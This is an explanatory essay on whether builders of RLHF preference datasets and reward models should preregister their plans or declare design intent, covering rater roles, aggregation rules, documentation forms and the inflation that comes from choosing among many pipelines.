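# Preregistration and declared design intent for alignment datasets and reward models

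## How human ratings become a reward model, and what preregistration is

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text. Its developers then tune it to give the answers they want. Much of this tuning uses preference data, which records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. The developers use these records to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A preference dataset is one kind of alignment dataset because it is meant to bring a model's behaviour into line with what people want.

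A researcher who preregisters a study writes down what it will test and how, then lodges the plan with a registry that dates it, before collecting the data. The practice is common in medicine and psychology but rare in natural language processing (NLP), the study of language by computer. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) reports that a search for the term in the field's main archive found four papers. People disagree about whether those who build alignment datasets and reward models should adopt preregistration, in full or in some weaker form, and their arguments depend on details of how ratings become a score.

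### One prompt, two answers

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly advises practising a few times, getting some sleep and not overthinking. The other sympathises, then suggests one quick run-through and choosing a point or two for the audience to remember. There is no answer key for choosing between them. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now often reward the model for being correct, without a rater. They use preference data for the rest, which Lambert describes as largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

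Suppose the developer shows both answers to five raters, and three choose the warm answer and two the blunt one. The form may offer five options, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight options, which rules out ties. Developers commonly discard the finer grades and keep only which answer won. The rater has only compared the two answers, so both may be poor or both correct.

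The developer now has to combine the five votes. Majority rule would select the warm answer and discard the two dissenting votes. The developer could instead keep the proportion of votes for the warm answer, 0.6.

The reward model comes next. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and answer into a single number, r. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that one item beats another in a paired comparison. For two answers y1 and y0 to the same prompt it runs:

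P(y1 beats y0) = sigmoid(r(y1) − r(y0)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that partway through training the reward model scores the warm answer 1.2 and the blunt answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the warm answer is about 69 per cent. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction because it depends only on the gap, so a reward score means nothing by itself.

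Training then adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model's prediction fits the label badly. For a plain win, the loss is −ln P, where P is the model's predicted probability of the labeled result. Here the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, if the warm answer is labeled the winner, and −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, if the other answer is.

The way the developer combined the votes matters here, more than one might expect. With the majority label, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so training pushes the gap above 0.8. With the proportion as the label, the best fit is the gap at which the sigmoid equals 0.6, which is about 0.41, and training pulls the gap down. The same five votes move the scores in opposite directions. (A real reward model fits many thousands of comparisons at once, so no one pair settles where its scores end up.)

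In the last step, the language model writes many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score only approximates what people wanted, and too much training against it makes the answers worse while the score still climbs, so developers also penalise the model for drifting far from where it started. Some developers skip the reward model and tune the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization, but someone still has to collect the votes and decide how to combine them.

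### Where someone has to choose

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of what raters are for, lists the decisions that the designer of an RLHF pipeline must make: how to select raters, word their instructions, check their work and combine their answers.

The target is what the ratings should represent. The five raters might have been told to pick the answer that best fits company guidelines, the one more likely to calm a nervous speaker, or the one they liked. Depending on the target, raters stand in for the developer, supply evidence about some fact, or decide on behalf of a wider public. The finished file can look identical in all these cases, with a prompt, two answers and a mark beside one of them.

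Ratings also depend on the rater pool, meaning the people who give them, and on the rules for recruiting, screening and removing those people. Most developers of well-known models buy ratings from firms that employ professional workforces. Lambert's open questions include how many people it takes to represent a given population and whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Dropping raters who give too many unexpected answers increases agreement within the pool, which is sensible if there is a right answer but makes less sense if the developer wants to find out what people think.

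The remaining choice is the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several ratings into one label or score. The arithmetic above shows what can depend on it. The underlying question is whether the two raters who preferred the blunt answer made a mistake.

Developers continue to make these choices after work begins. According to Lambert, a typical contract delivers ratings in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks on calibration, narrowing down the goals and methods, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. The answers being compared should also come from the current version of the model or a closely related one, because data gathered on other models' answers tend to work less well. Each new round of training therefore creates a need for new ratings. Any plan fixed in advance has to allow for these changes.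 Outsiders see very little of this process. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect them.

The rater is now often a language model. In constitutional AI, a method introduced by the developer Anthropic, a model reads the prompt, both answers and one or more written principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Much of the appeal is the price. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while a model's judgments are consistent but biased, and researchers have found that models tend to favour their own answers. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. A developer that uses a model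 still has to make all three choices, but it chooses a judge instead of a pool of raters, and the written principles define most of the target. The choices are easier to write down exactly and much cheaper to change, since a developer unhappy with the labels can reword the principles and run the whole job again.

### What preregistration involves

Researchers usually preregister a study on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. On the AsPredicted form, which van Miltenburg and colleagues reproduce, researchers first state whether any data already exist. They then give the hypothesis, the main quantity to measure and how they will measure it, the conditions, the exact analyses, the rule for excluding observations and the number of observations. They state this number in advance because a researcher who can stop at any time can keep collecting data until the result looks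 right. The site stamps the form with the date, which remains valid even if the researcher keeps the form private until the work is finished.

Researchers can depart from a preregistered plan, and most have to somewhere, but they should report each deviation and the reason for it. If the plan was specific enough, readers can also spot deviations that the researchers did not report.

Preregistration rests on a distinction between confirmatory and exploratory research. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) defines confirmatory research as work that tests precise hypotheses fixed beforehand, using data other than those that suggested the hypotheses, and often newly collected data. Exploratory research looks for patterns that might be worth testing, and its methods leave researchers free to follow the data. Neither is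 better, and one study can contain both. But when a researcher presents an exploratory finding as confirmatory, readers trust it more than they should. Lange and colleagues think this is common in research on statistical and computational methods, the part of science closest to reward modelling. They surveyed 115 biostatistics articles and concluded that most published studies of methods are essentially exploratory, even if some are presented as confirmatory.

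The best-known way of blurring the two is HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", which means presenting a hypothesis formed in the light of the results as though it had come before them. The social psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the word in *HARKing* (1998). He suspected that the practice does more harm than good but conceded that the question was complex and needed research. HARKing need not be dishonest because, as Lange and colleagues point out, hindsight can persuade researchers that they expected their results all along. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) distinguish HARKing from fishing, which people often confuse with it. Researchers who fish keep the hypothesis and change the experiment instead, trying one dataset after another until the favoured method wins.

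These ideas need some adapting for datasets, which are not hypotheses. Suppose a developer gathers ratings to capture what the general public prefers. The resulting reward model predicts public opinion badly but matches the company's own content policy fairly well, so the developer releases the data as a policy dataset and leaves out the original aim. There was no hypothesis to change, but readers no longer know that the rater pool and instructions were chosen for another purpose, which is the fact that would help them most in judging the data. This is post hoc reframing, which means changing a project's stated purpose or claim after its results are known, without saying so. Van Miltenburg and colleagues address something close to this when they discuss papers that present new datasets. They advise dataset builders to record the original purpose and how it shaped the sampling and annotation,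 in case the project later turns toward another goal.

A registered report is a stricter format in which researchers submit their plan to a journal. Reviewers judge the question and methods before any results exist, so they can catch design flaws while there is still time to fix them. If they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan or explain their deviations.

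### Where the practice came from

Medical researchers set up the first study registries in the 1960s, initially to help recruit patients for trials. Parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic powers, were early to adopt the idea of reviewing a plan before the data exist. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the idea to Martin Johnson, a psychologist who became professor of parapsychology at Utrecht in 1973. In his inaugural lecture the next year, Johnson proposed that experimenters write their paper first, leaving out only the data and their interpretation, and begin the experiment only after an editor had promised to publish the paper "regardless of the outcome of the experiment". He and a colleague, Sybo Schouten, then founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which printed a similar policy in every issue from 1976.

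For about seventeen years the journal published both kinds of paper, so Wiseman and colleagues could compare them. In the papers accepted in advance, 11 of 131 tests (8.4 per cent) gave a statistically significant result, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4 per cent) in the others. One would expect this difference if advance review curbed selective reporting, but authors chose their own route, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. As far as Wiseman and colleagues know, the editors did not keep the plans that authors sent in, so nobody can now check whether the finished papers followed them.

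Mainstream psychology took up preregistration decades later, and parapsychology again played a part. In 2011 a leading psychology journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show people sensing the future. Critics attributed the results to loose methods, then noticed that much of ordinary psychology used the same methods. In 2012 the University of Edinburgh opened a registry for parapsychology. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) reports that the registry requires researchers to declare whether a study is exploratory or confirmatory, reviews confirmatory plans closely, and lets nobody alter or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. The journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports in 2013 at the suggestion of the psychologist Chris Chambers, and by 2019 more than a hundred journals accepted them. In June 2026 *Nature* opened the format to every discipline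 it covers, including engineering. The journal had previously offered it only in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences, and largely for confirmatory work, according to the publisher's announcement, *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026).

### Stating a purpose and proving its date

A developer can be open about a dataset's purpose without registering anything. A declared design intent is a public statement, written at any time, of the target and why the rater pool and aggregation rule suit it. It might appear in the paper that presents the dataset or in a datasheet, a standard form that some builders publish with their data. Readers learn from it what the developer meant, or at least what the developer now claims to have meant. The developer of the policy dataset in the example above could write a clear and complete declaration the week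 before release.

A preregistration may contain the same sentences, but a third party also holds proof of when the developer wrote them, so a reader can compare the plan with the finished dataset. The date stamp shows only that the document existed on a certain day. The developer may already have looked at the data, or may have registered several competing plans to choose among later, and van Miltenburg and colleagues admit that no registry can wholly prevent either.

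People who agree on all of this still disagree about what developers of alignment datasets and reward models should have to do. Some hold that developers should state the target publicly and explain why the pool and the rule suit it, and that having the statement matters much more than its date. Others want developers to file all three choices with a registry before collecting any ratings, so that outsiders can check the result against the plan. Sceptics would leave the choices open. They argue that developers often learn what their data are good for only by looking at them, and that a compulsory plan would burden honest researchers while doing little to stop dishonest ones.

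## The case for stating the purpose of the data

People who would settle for a public statement of purpose think the usual problem with alignment data is that developers collect thousands of comparisons without saying, and perhaps without deciding, what a rater's choice is supposed to represent. Outsiders then cannot judge whether the developer hired suitable raters, or whether a split vote means that someone made a mistake. These people want developers to state the purpose clearly and give reasons for it, but would not require them to commit to anything before the work begins.

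*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) made an early version of this argument about tasks such as detecting hate speech. Dataset builders can survey what different people believe, or have all annotators apply one belief set out in written guidelines. Both approaches are legitimate, but builders who choose neither, as most had done until then, get data that neither capture the range of opinion nor reflect a consistent standard.

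A small experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports the case for stating the purpose of the data. Sixty raters, in three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement within each group was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The group asked for its personal feelings scored 0.20, and the group given detailed guidelines scored 0.78. The third group, asked whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech" but given only a short definition, scored 0.15. Raters in that group seem to have fallen back on their own views, although they were asked to apply a standard.

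### What a rater is there to do

Coyne makes a similar argument about RLHF, though he does not discuss preregistration. On his account, raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply evidence about something the designers want to know, or settle the question with an authority that the designers must respect even when they disagree. He wants designers to work out which role they intend and make every part of the pipeline suit it.

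In the earlier example of the panicking speaker, three of five raters chose the warm answer and two chose the blunt one. If the raters are there to extend the developer's judgment, the developer should recruit people likely to choose as its own staff would, and drop those who keep diverging. The instructions should point to the developer's standards, as in Coyne's sample wording, "Which best fits company policy?" The developer can check the work against gold labels, answers supplied by its own staff. Because the raters have a single standard to match, the two dissenting votes are noise and a majority label is enough. If the staff then look at the pair and prefer the blunt answer, they can overrule the majority.

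If the developer instead wants evidence on a factual matter, such as which answer is more likely to steady a nervous speaker, it needs raters who know about the subject and a question that calls on their knowledge. Agreement between raters is then a sensible check, since people judging the same fact should tend to converge. Majority rule is also defensible, by an argument from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of five raters has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. A developer with no special expertise would be ignoring good evidence if it overruled such a vote.

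Raters can also be evidence of what a community thinks. The pool should then represent that community or consist of people who are good at judging its views, and a suitable question is whether most people would find an answer offensive. The usual checks, agreement among raters and comparison with gold labels from the developer's staff, are misleading for this purpose. If the community is split 60 to 40, unanimous ratings are a sign of error, and the staff's own labels are irrelevant. The developer should keep the proportion, 0.6, because it set out to measure the split.

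Authority is the most demanding role. Coyne compares raters who hold it to a small legislature. No single rater can hold it, but a group can if the developer selects the group at random, or so that it represents the population, and agrees to be bound by its decision. The wording of the question should make clear that the raters are deciding something, such as whether the system should be able to produce a given answer. Neither agreement among raters nor gold labels can validate the result, because no correct answer exists independently of the vote. Majority rule is the natural starting point, though only as a fair way to settle a dispute, and a designer may need to give extra weight to a minority that would otherwise lose every time. In the example, the warm answer wins and the developer must accept it.

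So the two raters who preferred the blunt answer may have misread company policy, got a fact wrong, reported a view that 40 per cent of people hold, or been outvoted.

Some of these roles can coexist. A jury's verdict carries weight both because jurors are likely to find the truth and because the court picked them at random. But a developer cannot combine extension with authority, because raters chosen for agreeing with the developer lack the independence that authority requires. Coyne also doubts that one role will suit everything a chatbot does. He would treat tone as the company's own business, medication doses as a matter for evidence, and offensiveness as a question about community standards, and he would want raters with authority to decide whether a model should take a stance on a disputed election. He therefore recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities, which makes the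 remedy more expensive than it first appears. A developer that asks only which answer is better overall may have no single purpose to declare.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic declared in 2022

Two well-known projects show how much a published statement can tell a reader. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned by RLHF, and has a whole section on whom the researchers were aligning the model to. Coyne quotes one of their answers, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and classes the project as extension.

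Much of the design fits that purpose. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75 per cent. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Most comparisons had only one rater, so there was usually nothing to aggregate.

Ouyang and colleagues list the contractors first among the groups that influenced their data, the researchers second, and OpenAI's customers, whose prompts shaped the training data, third. Elsewhere they write that they align to the inferred intention of the user, and they add that they are not claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. This is candid and more informative than most papers of its kind. But a list of everyone who influenced the data does not define a target, so a reader still cannot tell for certain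 whether a surprising label is a mistake.

The same paper reports that contractors labeling the training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, contractors reversed that order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers "really care about". The instructions also "evolved over the course of the project", partly because the researchers came to better understand what they wanted to measure. These details would help someone decide whether to reuse the comparisons to teach a model caution.

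In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to test a training method, not to define "helpful" and "harmless". "For the most part we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts", they write. They picked workers for the quality of their writing, conjecturing that good writers are also good judges. They did not filter workers for agreement, and later found that workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63 per cent of the time. That figure would be alarming if the workers were meant to extend the researchers' own judgement, but it matters much less if they were meant to be an independent source.

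Coyne classes this project under evidence, citing Bai and colleagues' hope for the "wisdom of the crowd". That seems fair, but it is unclear what the data are evidence of. When Anthropic reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80 per cent of the data. That is too few to represent a public, and nobody had chosen them as experts on harm. Bai and colleagues write that they avoided the question of how deployed models should behave, but they also released their helpfulness comparisons for others to use. A developer that trains a public assistant on those comparisons is in effect using them to answer a question that the collectors deliberately set aside.

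To collect their harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had workers try to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then choose the more harmful of two replies. They explain that this suited their other research on harmful behaviour, but they believe it made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advise other developers who want harmless models to have workers choose the less harmful reply instead. A design made for one purpose therefore served another badly, and readers learned this from an ordinary paper rather than a registry.

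### Pipelines that work against themselves

Coyne describes several ways a pipeline can go wrong when its designers are unclear about the raters' role. The first is self-defeat, in which parts of the design undermine one another, as when a developer wants community standards but removes raters who disagree with its staff.

His examples from real projects are minor, as he says, and not very convincing. He objects that OpenAI wanted raters to mirror its researchers, yet tested candidates on spotting sensitive speech and had them assess their own ability to spot it for different groups. He thinks both measure independent knowledge. But Ouyang and colleagues scored the spotting test by agreement with their own labels, which is what extension requires, so only the self-assessment is out of place. He also objects that Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers on Slack and so diluted their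 judgment with its own. But Bai and colleagues write that they used Slack to make sure the pay was fair and to hear about problems.

Fragmentation occurs when the instructions don't make the raters' role clear. Some raters apply what they take to be company policy, others follow their own conscience, and the dataset mixes the two. Coyne's example is an instruction to InstructGPT's raters to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose standard applies. The sentence comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, not from those for the training data, and about a page of definitions and rules follows it. His complaint still holds, because the rule for borderline cases is to consider which answer the rater would rather receive from a customer assistant, which makes the policy a matter of personal taste. Coyne suggests that such instructions may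 partly explain why raters in this field so often disagree. This is a conjecture, although the third group in the hate speech experiment behaved much as he would predict.

Misattribution occurs when the public account of a pipeline does not match the pipeline. Coyne names no developer that has done this. He compares it to "agency laundering", a term from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham. For example, a company might announce that a representative panel decides how its chatbot handles politics, but screen the panel for agreement with its staff. If the chatbot does harm, the company can blame the panel, although the company kept control of the decision.

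Documentation helps with some of these problems more than others. A clear statement of the role prevents fragmentation if the raters see it, not just the paper's readers. A published design lets outsiders look for self-defeat and check a critic's claims, as with Coyne's two examples. Misattribution is a fault in the documentation itself, and more writing by the same people will not fix it.

### Forms for recording a purpose

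*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes one of several standard forms for this kind of disclosure. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues modeled it on the sheets that come with every electronic component and list its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Their questions run from a dataset's motivation through its collection and labeling to its maintenance, and the first is "For what purpose was the dataset created?" They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and oppose filling in the form automatically, because they want builders to reflect, and perhaps change course, as they write.

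In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed the data statement, a narrower format for language data. According to *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022), the long version covers the reasons for selecting the texts, the variety of language, and the demographics of the speakers and annotators. A reader would learn a lot about the rater pool from this, but little about the aggregation rule.

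*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) comes closest to what Coyne's argument requires. Its questions cover the exact instructions, whether certain perspectives "should be privileged", and how individual answers relate to the final labels. It recommends choosing raters to suit the dataset's purpose instead of for convenience. It also works through a hypothetical project to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The team tells its raters to expect a variety of interpretations and to give their own best judgment. It then screens out anyone who fails to mark as toxic several tweets that the team had agreed were unambiguous. The team wants to exclude raters who take part in hateful online communities, which is reasonable, but in Coyne's terms it is checking a survey of opinion against gold labels. The completed form lets a reader see both decisions together, though it doesn't remove the tension between them.

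The forms can also blur the distinctions that matter most here. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes recording whether the annotators were experts, non-experts or an AI model, and whether they had guidelines. It defines an expert as a subject-matter specialist "or someone from the task's target demographic", so a cardiologist and an ordinary member of the public could receive the same label despite being chosen for quite different reasons.

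Reward Reports extend the idea from the data to the whole system that learns from them. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that a single description soon becomes outdated when developers keep retraining a system on feedback from its users. One of the report's six sections, on "optimization intent", covers the system's goal, the measures built into the reward, measures that the designers monitor but do not reward, and known ways such systems have failed. The last section lists events that should trigger a revision and includes a changelog with the date of each update and the reason for it. A changelog would suit preference data well because developers often revise their instructions between batches.

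Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract what 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 reported about 2,667 annotation tasks. The model matched the reference labels only moderately well, though about as well as human readers matched one another. Papers often stated how the researchers had recruited annotators and how much they had labeled. They often left out the annotators' training and background, how the researchers resolved disagreements, and the level of agreement. Reporting improved over the period but stayed uneven. The audit records little about purpose. It sorts the intended use of the judgments into building a resource, measuring human performance and evaluating a model's output, so a paper can do well on it without stating whether its annotators were applying a policy or giving an opinion.

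### Intentions for a model and intentions for a dataset

Developers publish statements of how they want their models to behave, such as the new constitution Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 and OpenAI's Model Spec. But a model's intended behaviour is different from what a particular set of ratings measures. Suppose such a document called for warmth toward anxious users. A batch of comparisons favouring the warm answer might come from contractors applying the document, members of the public who had never seen it, or a language model that had read one sentence of it. The labels would mean something different in each case, even though the intended behaviour was the same.

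The gap is narrowest in constitutional AI, where written principles directly guide the labeling. Even there, Coyne sees mixed roles. The designers choose the principles, so to that extent the labeling model extends their judgment. But the model applies those principles using an understanding of words like "harmful" learned from its training text, which may reflect community standards, some independent moral reasoning, or both. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles, so the model extends that group's judgment instead of the company's. A published specification could well serve as the target for ratings that follow it, but the developer would have to say so and identify those ratings.

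### From stating to justifying

A bare statement of purpose is easy to write. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) ask for more in the neighbouring field of safety testing. Developers test whether a model could do something dangerous by giving it easier stand-in tasks. If the model fails them, the developer infers that it would fail at the dangerous task too. This inference assumes that doing the dangerous task requires the ability to do the stand-in tasks, but a model might find another route. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify every such assumption, and to submit the justification to outside experts. Without that justification, they argue, a test result supports no conclusion beyond the test itself.

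They do not discuss preference data, but their reasoning applies to it fairly well. A developer that claims to have captured what the public wants is assuming that its raters resemble the public, that its wording drew out the raters' own preferences, and that its aggregation rule preserved those preferences. If it cannot defend these assumptions, it can claim only to have learned what certain people chose on certain prompts. Requiring that defense sets a stricter standard than a datasheet does, since Gebru and colleagues expressly do not offer datasheets as verification or as a demonstration that the data measure what the builder intended.

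The stricter standard is also less voluntary, because Barnett and Thiergart would let regulators stop development when a justification is inadequate. With that penalty, developers could no longer use declaring and justifying to avoid commitments.

### A purpose written afterwards

The weakness of this approach is timing, because every one of these forms works just as well after the event. Gebru and colleagues recommend reading their questions before collecting any data, but builders answer most of them later, and the two sample datasheets describe existing datasets. Gilbert and colleagues compiled their main example, a report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, from material its designers released at deployment. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), which first proposed Reward Reports, presented them as "*ex ante* documentation" (written beforehand). The later paper describes them as living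 documents, intended to remove the distinction between specifying in advance and evaluating afterwards. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) notes that even a retroactive data statement has value, though it will be poorer unless the builder kept strict records. That caveat concerns forgetting, but rationalisation is harder to deal with, because the writer may remember everything and may also be sincere.

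The developer that collected public preferences and then released them as a policy dataset could use Coyne's framework to write a persuasive declaration. It could say that the raters were an extension of the company's judgment and that disagreement among them was noise. The declaration would read exactly like one from a developer that had intended this from the start.

Full documentation can sometimes expose the switch. If the developer also publishes its recruitment rules and exact instructions, a reader will see that it sought a cross-section of the public and asked them to pick the answer they liked, which nobody would do when designing a policy dataset. But this works only if the record is complete, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that builders often omit parts of it. The design must also be specific enough to contradict the new story. Coyne points out that some instructions are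 thin enough to fit any of his roles, and he thinks that many, perhaps most, in the RLHF literature leave the role unclear. If raters saw only "Which answer is better?", a reader can't tell from the file whether the stated purpose is the original one or was adopted later.

Readers can believe the admissions by OpenAI and Anthropic even without a date stamp, because few researchers would later invent an unflattering story in which they trained for one priority and evaluated for another. A declaration that fits the finished product perfectly deserves more suspicion. Developers can also keep a public record of changes with little effort. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* describes a project whose maintainers keep both their data and their guidelines in a public repository, so that outsiders can follow every change. A changelog started on the day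 of release would not show outsiders the earlier changes.

Stating the purpose in advance matters more for claims about how well a project succeeded than for describing the data. Without an advance statement, a developer may compare its reward model with public opinion, then with expert advice, then with its own policy, and announce whichever it fitted best as the purpose all along. Every sentence of the resulting datasheet could be true except the one about purpose, and readers would have no way of knowing how many targets the developer had tried. But if a representative sample of people gave their own preferences, the data are evidence of public preference, whatever the developer intended and whenever it wrote that down. Someone choosing a dataset needs to know about the raters, the wording and the rule, and an accurate description supplies all of that even if it is written late.

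## The case for registering the plan before collection

An accurate description, even a late one, tells a reader what is in a dataset. It doesn't tell the reader how many other versions the developer tried before settling on this one. People who want developers to register their plans think this omission is serious enough to justify the extra work. Their argument has five premises:

1. The target, the rater pool and the aggregation rule are open choices. A competent developer could defend several versions of each.
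2. Different versions give different results.
3. A developer who chooses after seeing the results can pick the most flattering version, perhaps without meaning to.
4. Readers cannot detect this from the finished paper.
5. Readers can detect it if the developer lodged a dated plan before collecting any ratings.

They conclude that a developer who wants outsiders to believe a claim about a dataset or a reward model should register the plan behind it. Van Miltenburg and colleagues made a similar argument for NLP in general in 2021, before most of the evidence about ratings appeared.

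### Choices that a developer could defend either way

Few people dispute that these design choices have no single settled answer. Coyne compared existing RLHF pipelines and found that their designers had answered the same questions "in strikingly different ways", with justifications that were "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". OpenAI screened its contractors for agreement with its own researchers and Anthropic did not, and neither approach was obviously wrong.

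A single filtering choice can considerably change a dataset's results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Some raters gave very different scores to prompts that meant nearly the same thing, and many developers would drop those raters to improve quality. In small samples of the kind common in RLHF, dropping them flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. It also tends to shift verdicts toward harmful, because the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher on average.

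A developer could drop inconsistent raters to make a dataset more cautious or keep them to make it more permissive, and either choice would sound reasonable if justified as improving quality or representing everybody, respectively. Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle whether dropping these raters produces a better reward model.

### The best of twenty pipelines

Suppose a developer has two rater pools, a survey panel and a firm's professional raters. It could aggregate their judgments in five ways: a majority vote, the plain proportion, a proportion that gives reliable raters more weight, a rule that discards closely split pairs, or a rule that counts only strong preferences. It could also keep or remove inconsistent raters. That makes 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 pipelines, and a reviewer might accept any of them. The developer trains a reward model with each pipeline and measures, in percentage points,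 how much better it predicts people's choices than an older reward model does.

Now suppose that the true gain is zero for all twenty. The measured gains will still differ, because each depends partly on which people and prompts happened to end up in the sample. Let this chance variation follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, and treat the twenty results as independent. A developer that had committed itself to one pipeline would report a gain of zero on average. A developer that reports the best of the twenty would, on average, report

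2 × 20 ∫ x Φ(x)¹⁹ φ(x) dx ≈ 2 × 1.87 ≈ 3.7 points

The integral runs over all values of x and is a case of the general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. For x to be the largest of twenty draws, one draw has to land on x and the other nineteen have to fall below it. The factor of 20 counts the draws that could land on x, and the power of 19 accounts for the rest falling below it.

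A single pipeline chosen in advance would show a gain of 3.7 points or more by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so a reader who thinks the developer tried just one will take the gain seriously. The inflation grows fastest over the first few attempts. The best of five pipelines would show a gain of about 2.3 points, and the best of a hundred about 5.

In practice the figure would be smaller than 3.7, because the pipelines share data. All twenty use the same prompts, and ten start from the same pool's ratings. A majority vote and a plain proportion also agree about which answer won in nearly every pair. If the test prompts happen to suit the new data, all the gains rise together, and the developer gets no extra advantage from choosing among them. If any two gains have a correlation of ρ, each gain consists of a shared part and an independent part, and only the independent part, with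 a standard deviation of 2√(1 − ρ), affects which pipeline has the largest gain. The expected best is then about 3.7 × √(1 − ρ), which is 2.6 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.7 at 0.8. Registration removes only this inflation from choosing, because the shared luck affects a developer that registered one pipeline just as much.

Chatbot Arena is a public site that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. A 17-point gap is unsurprising when each score has a margin of error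 of about 20 points, but a company could publish only the higher score. The paper's simulations are harder to rely on because its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty.

Choosing between sets of labels is much easier when a language model does the rating, because trying a new prompt takes almost no effort. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from social science with 18 models and several phrasings of each prompt. It ran statistical tests that a researcher might run on the labels, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. In 94.4 per cent of the cases where the reference labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven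 best models, the figure was 69.7 per cent.

These numbers show what a determined researcher could do, not what researchers usually do, and they concern significance tests instead of reward models. Baumann and colleagues also found that a researcher with no such intention, who picked a reasonable model and prompt at random, would still reach a wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time, even with the best models. Registration would not fix that, because the errors are already in the labels. It would only stop the researcher from choosing the configuration whose errors produce the result they want. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering several configurations and reporting all of them, and they stress collecting some human labels as well.

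### What readers of the finished paper can see

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, writes that many design choices "leave no visible trace in published work". A paper may report results from one model without mentioning that the researchers also tried two others, or print one prompt and omit the dozens of drafts before it. Vaccaro demonstrates the problem with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. The experiment used nine models and covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher could write a respectable paper around any of these results, and could call the finding robust by presenting three models that happened to agree.

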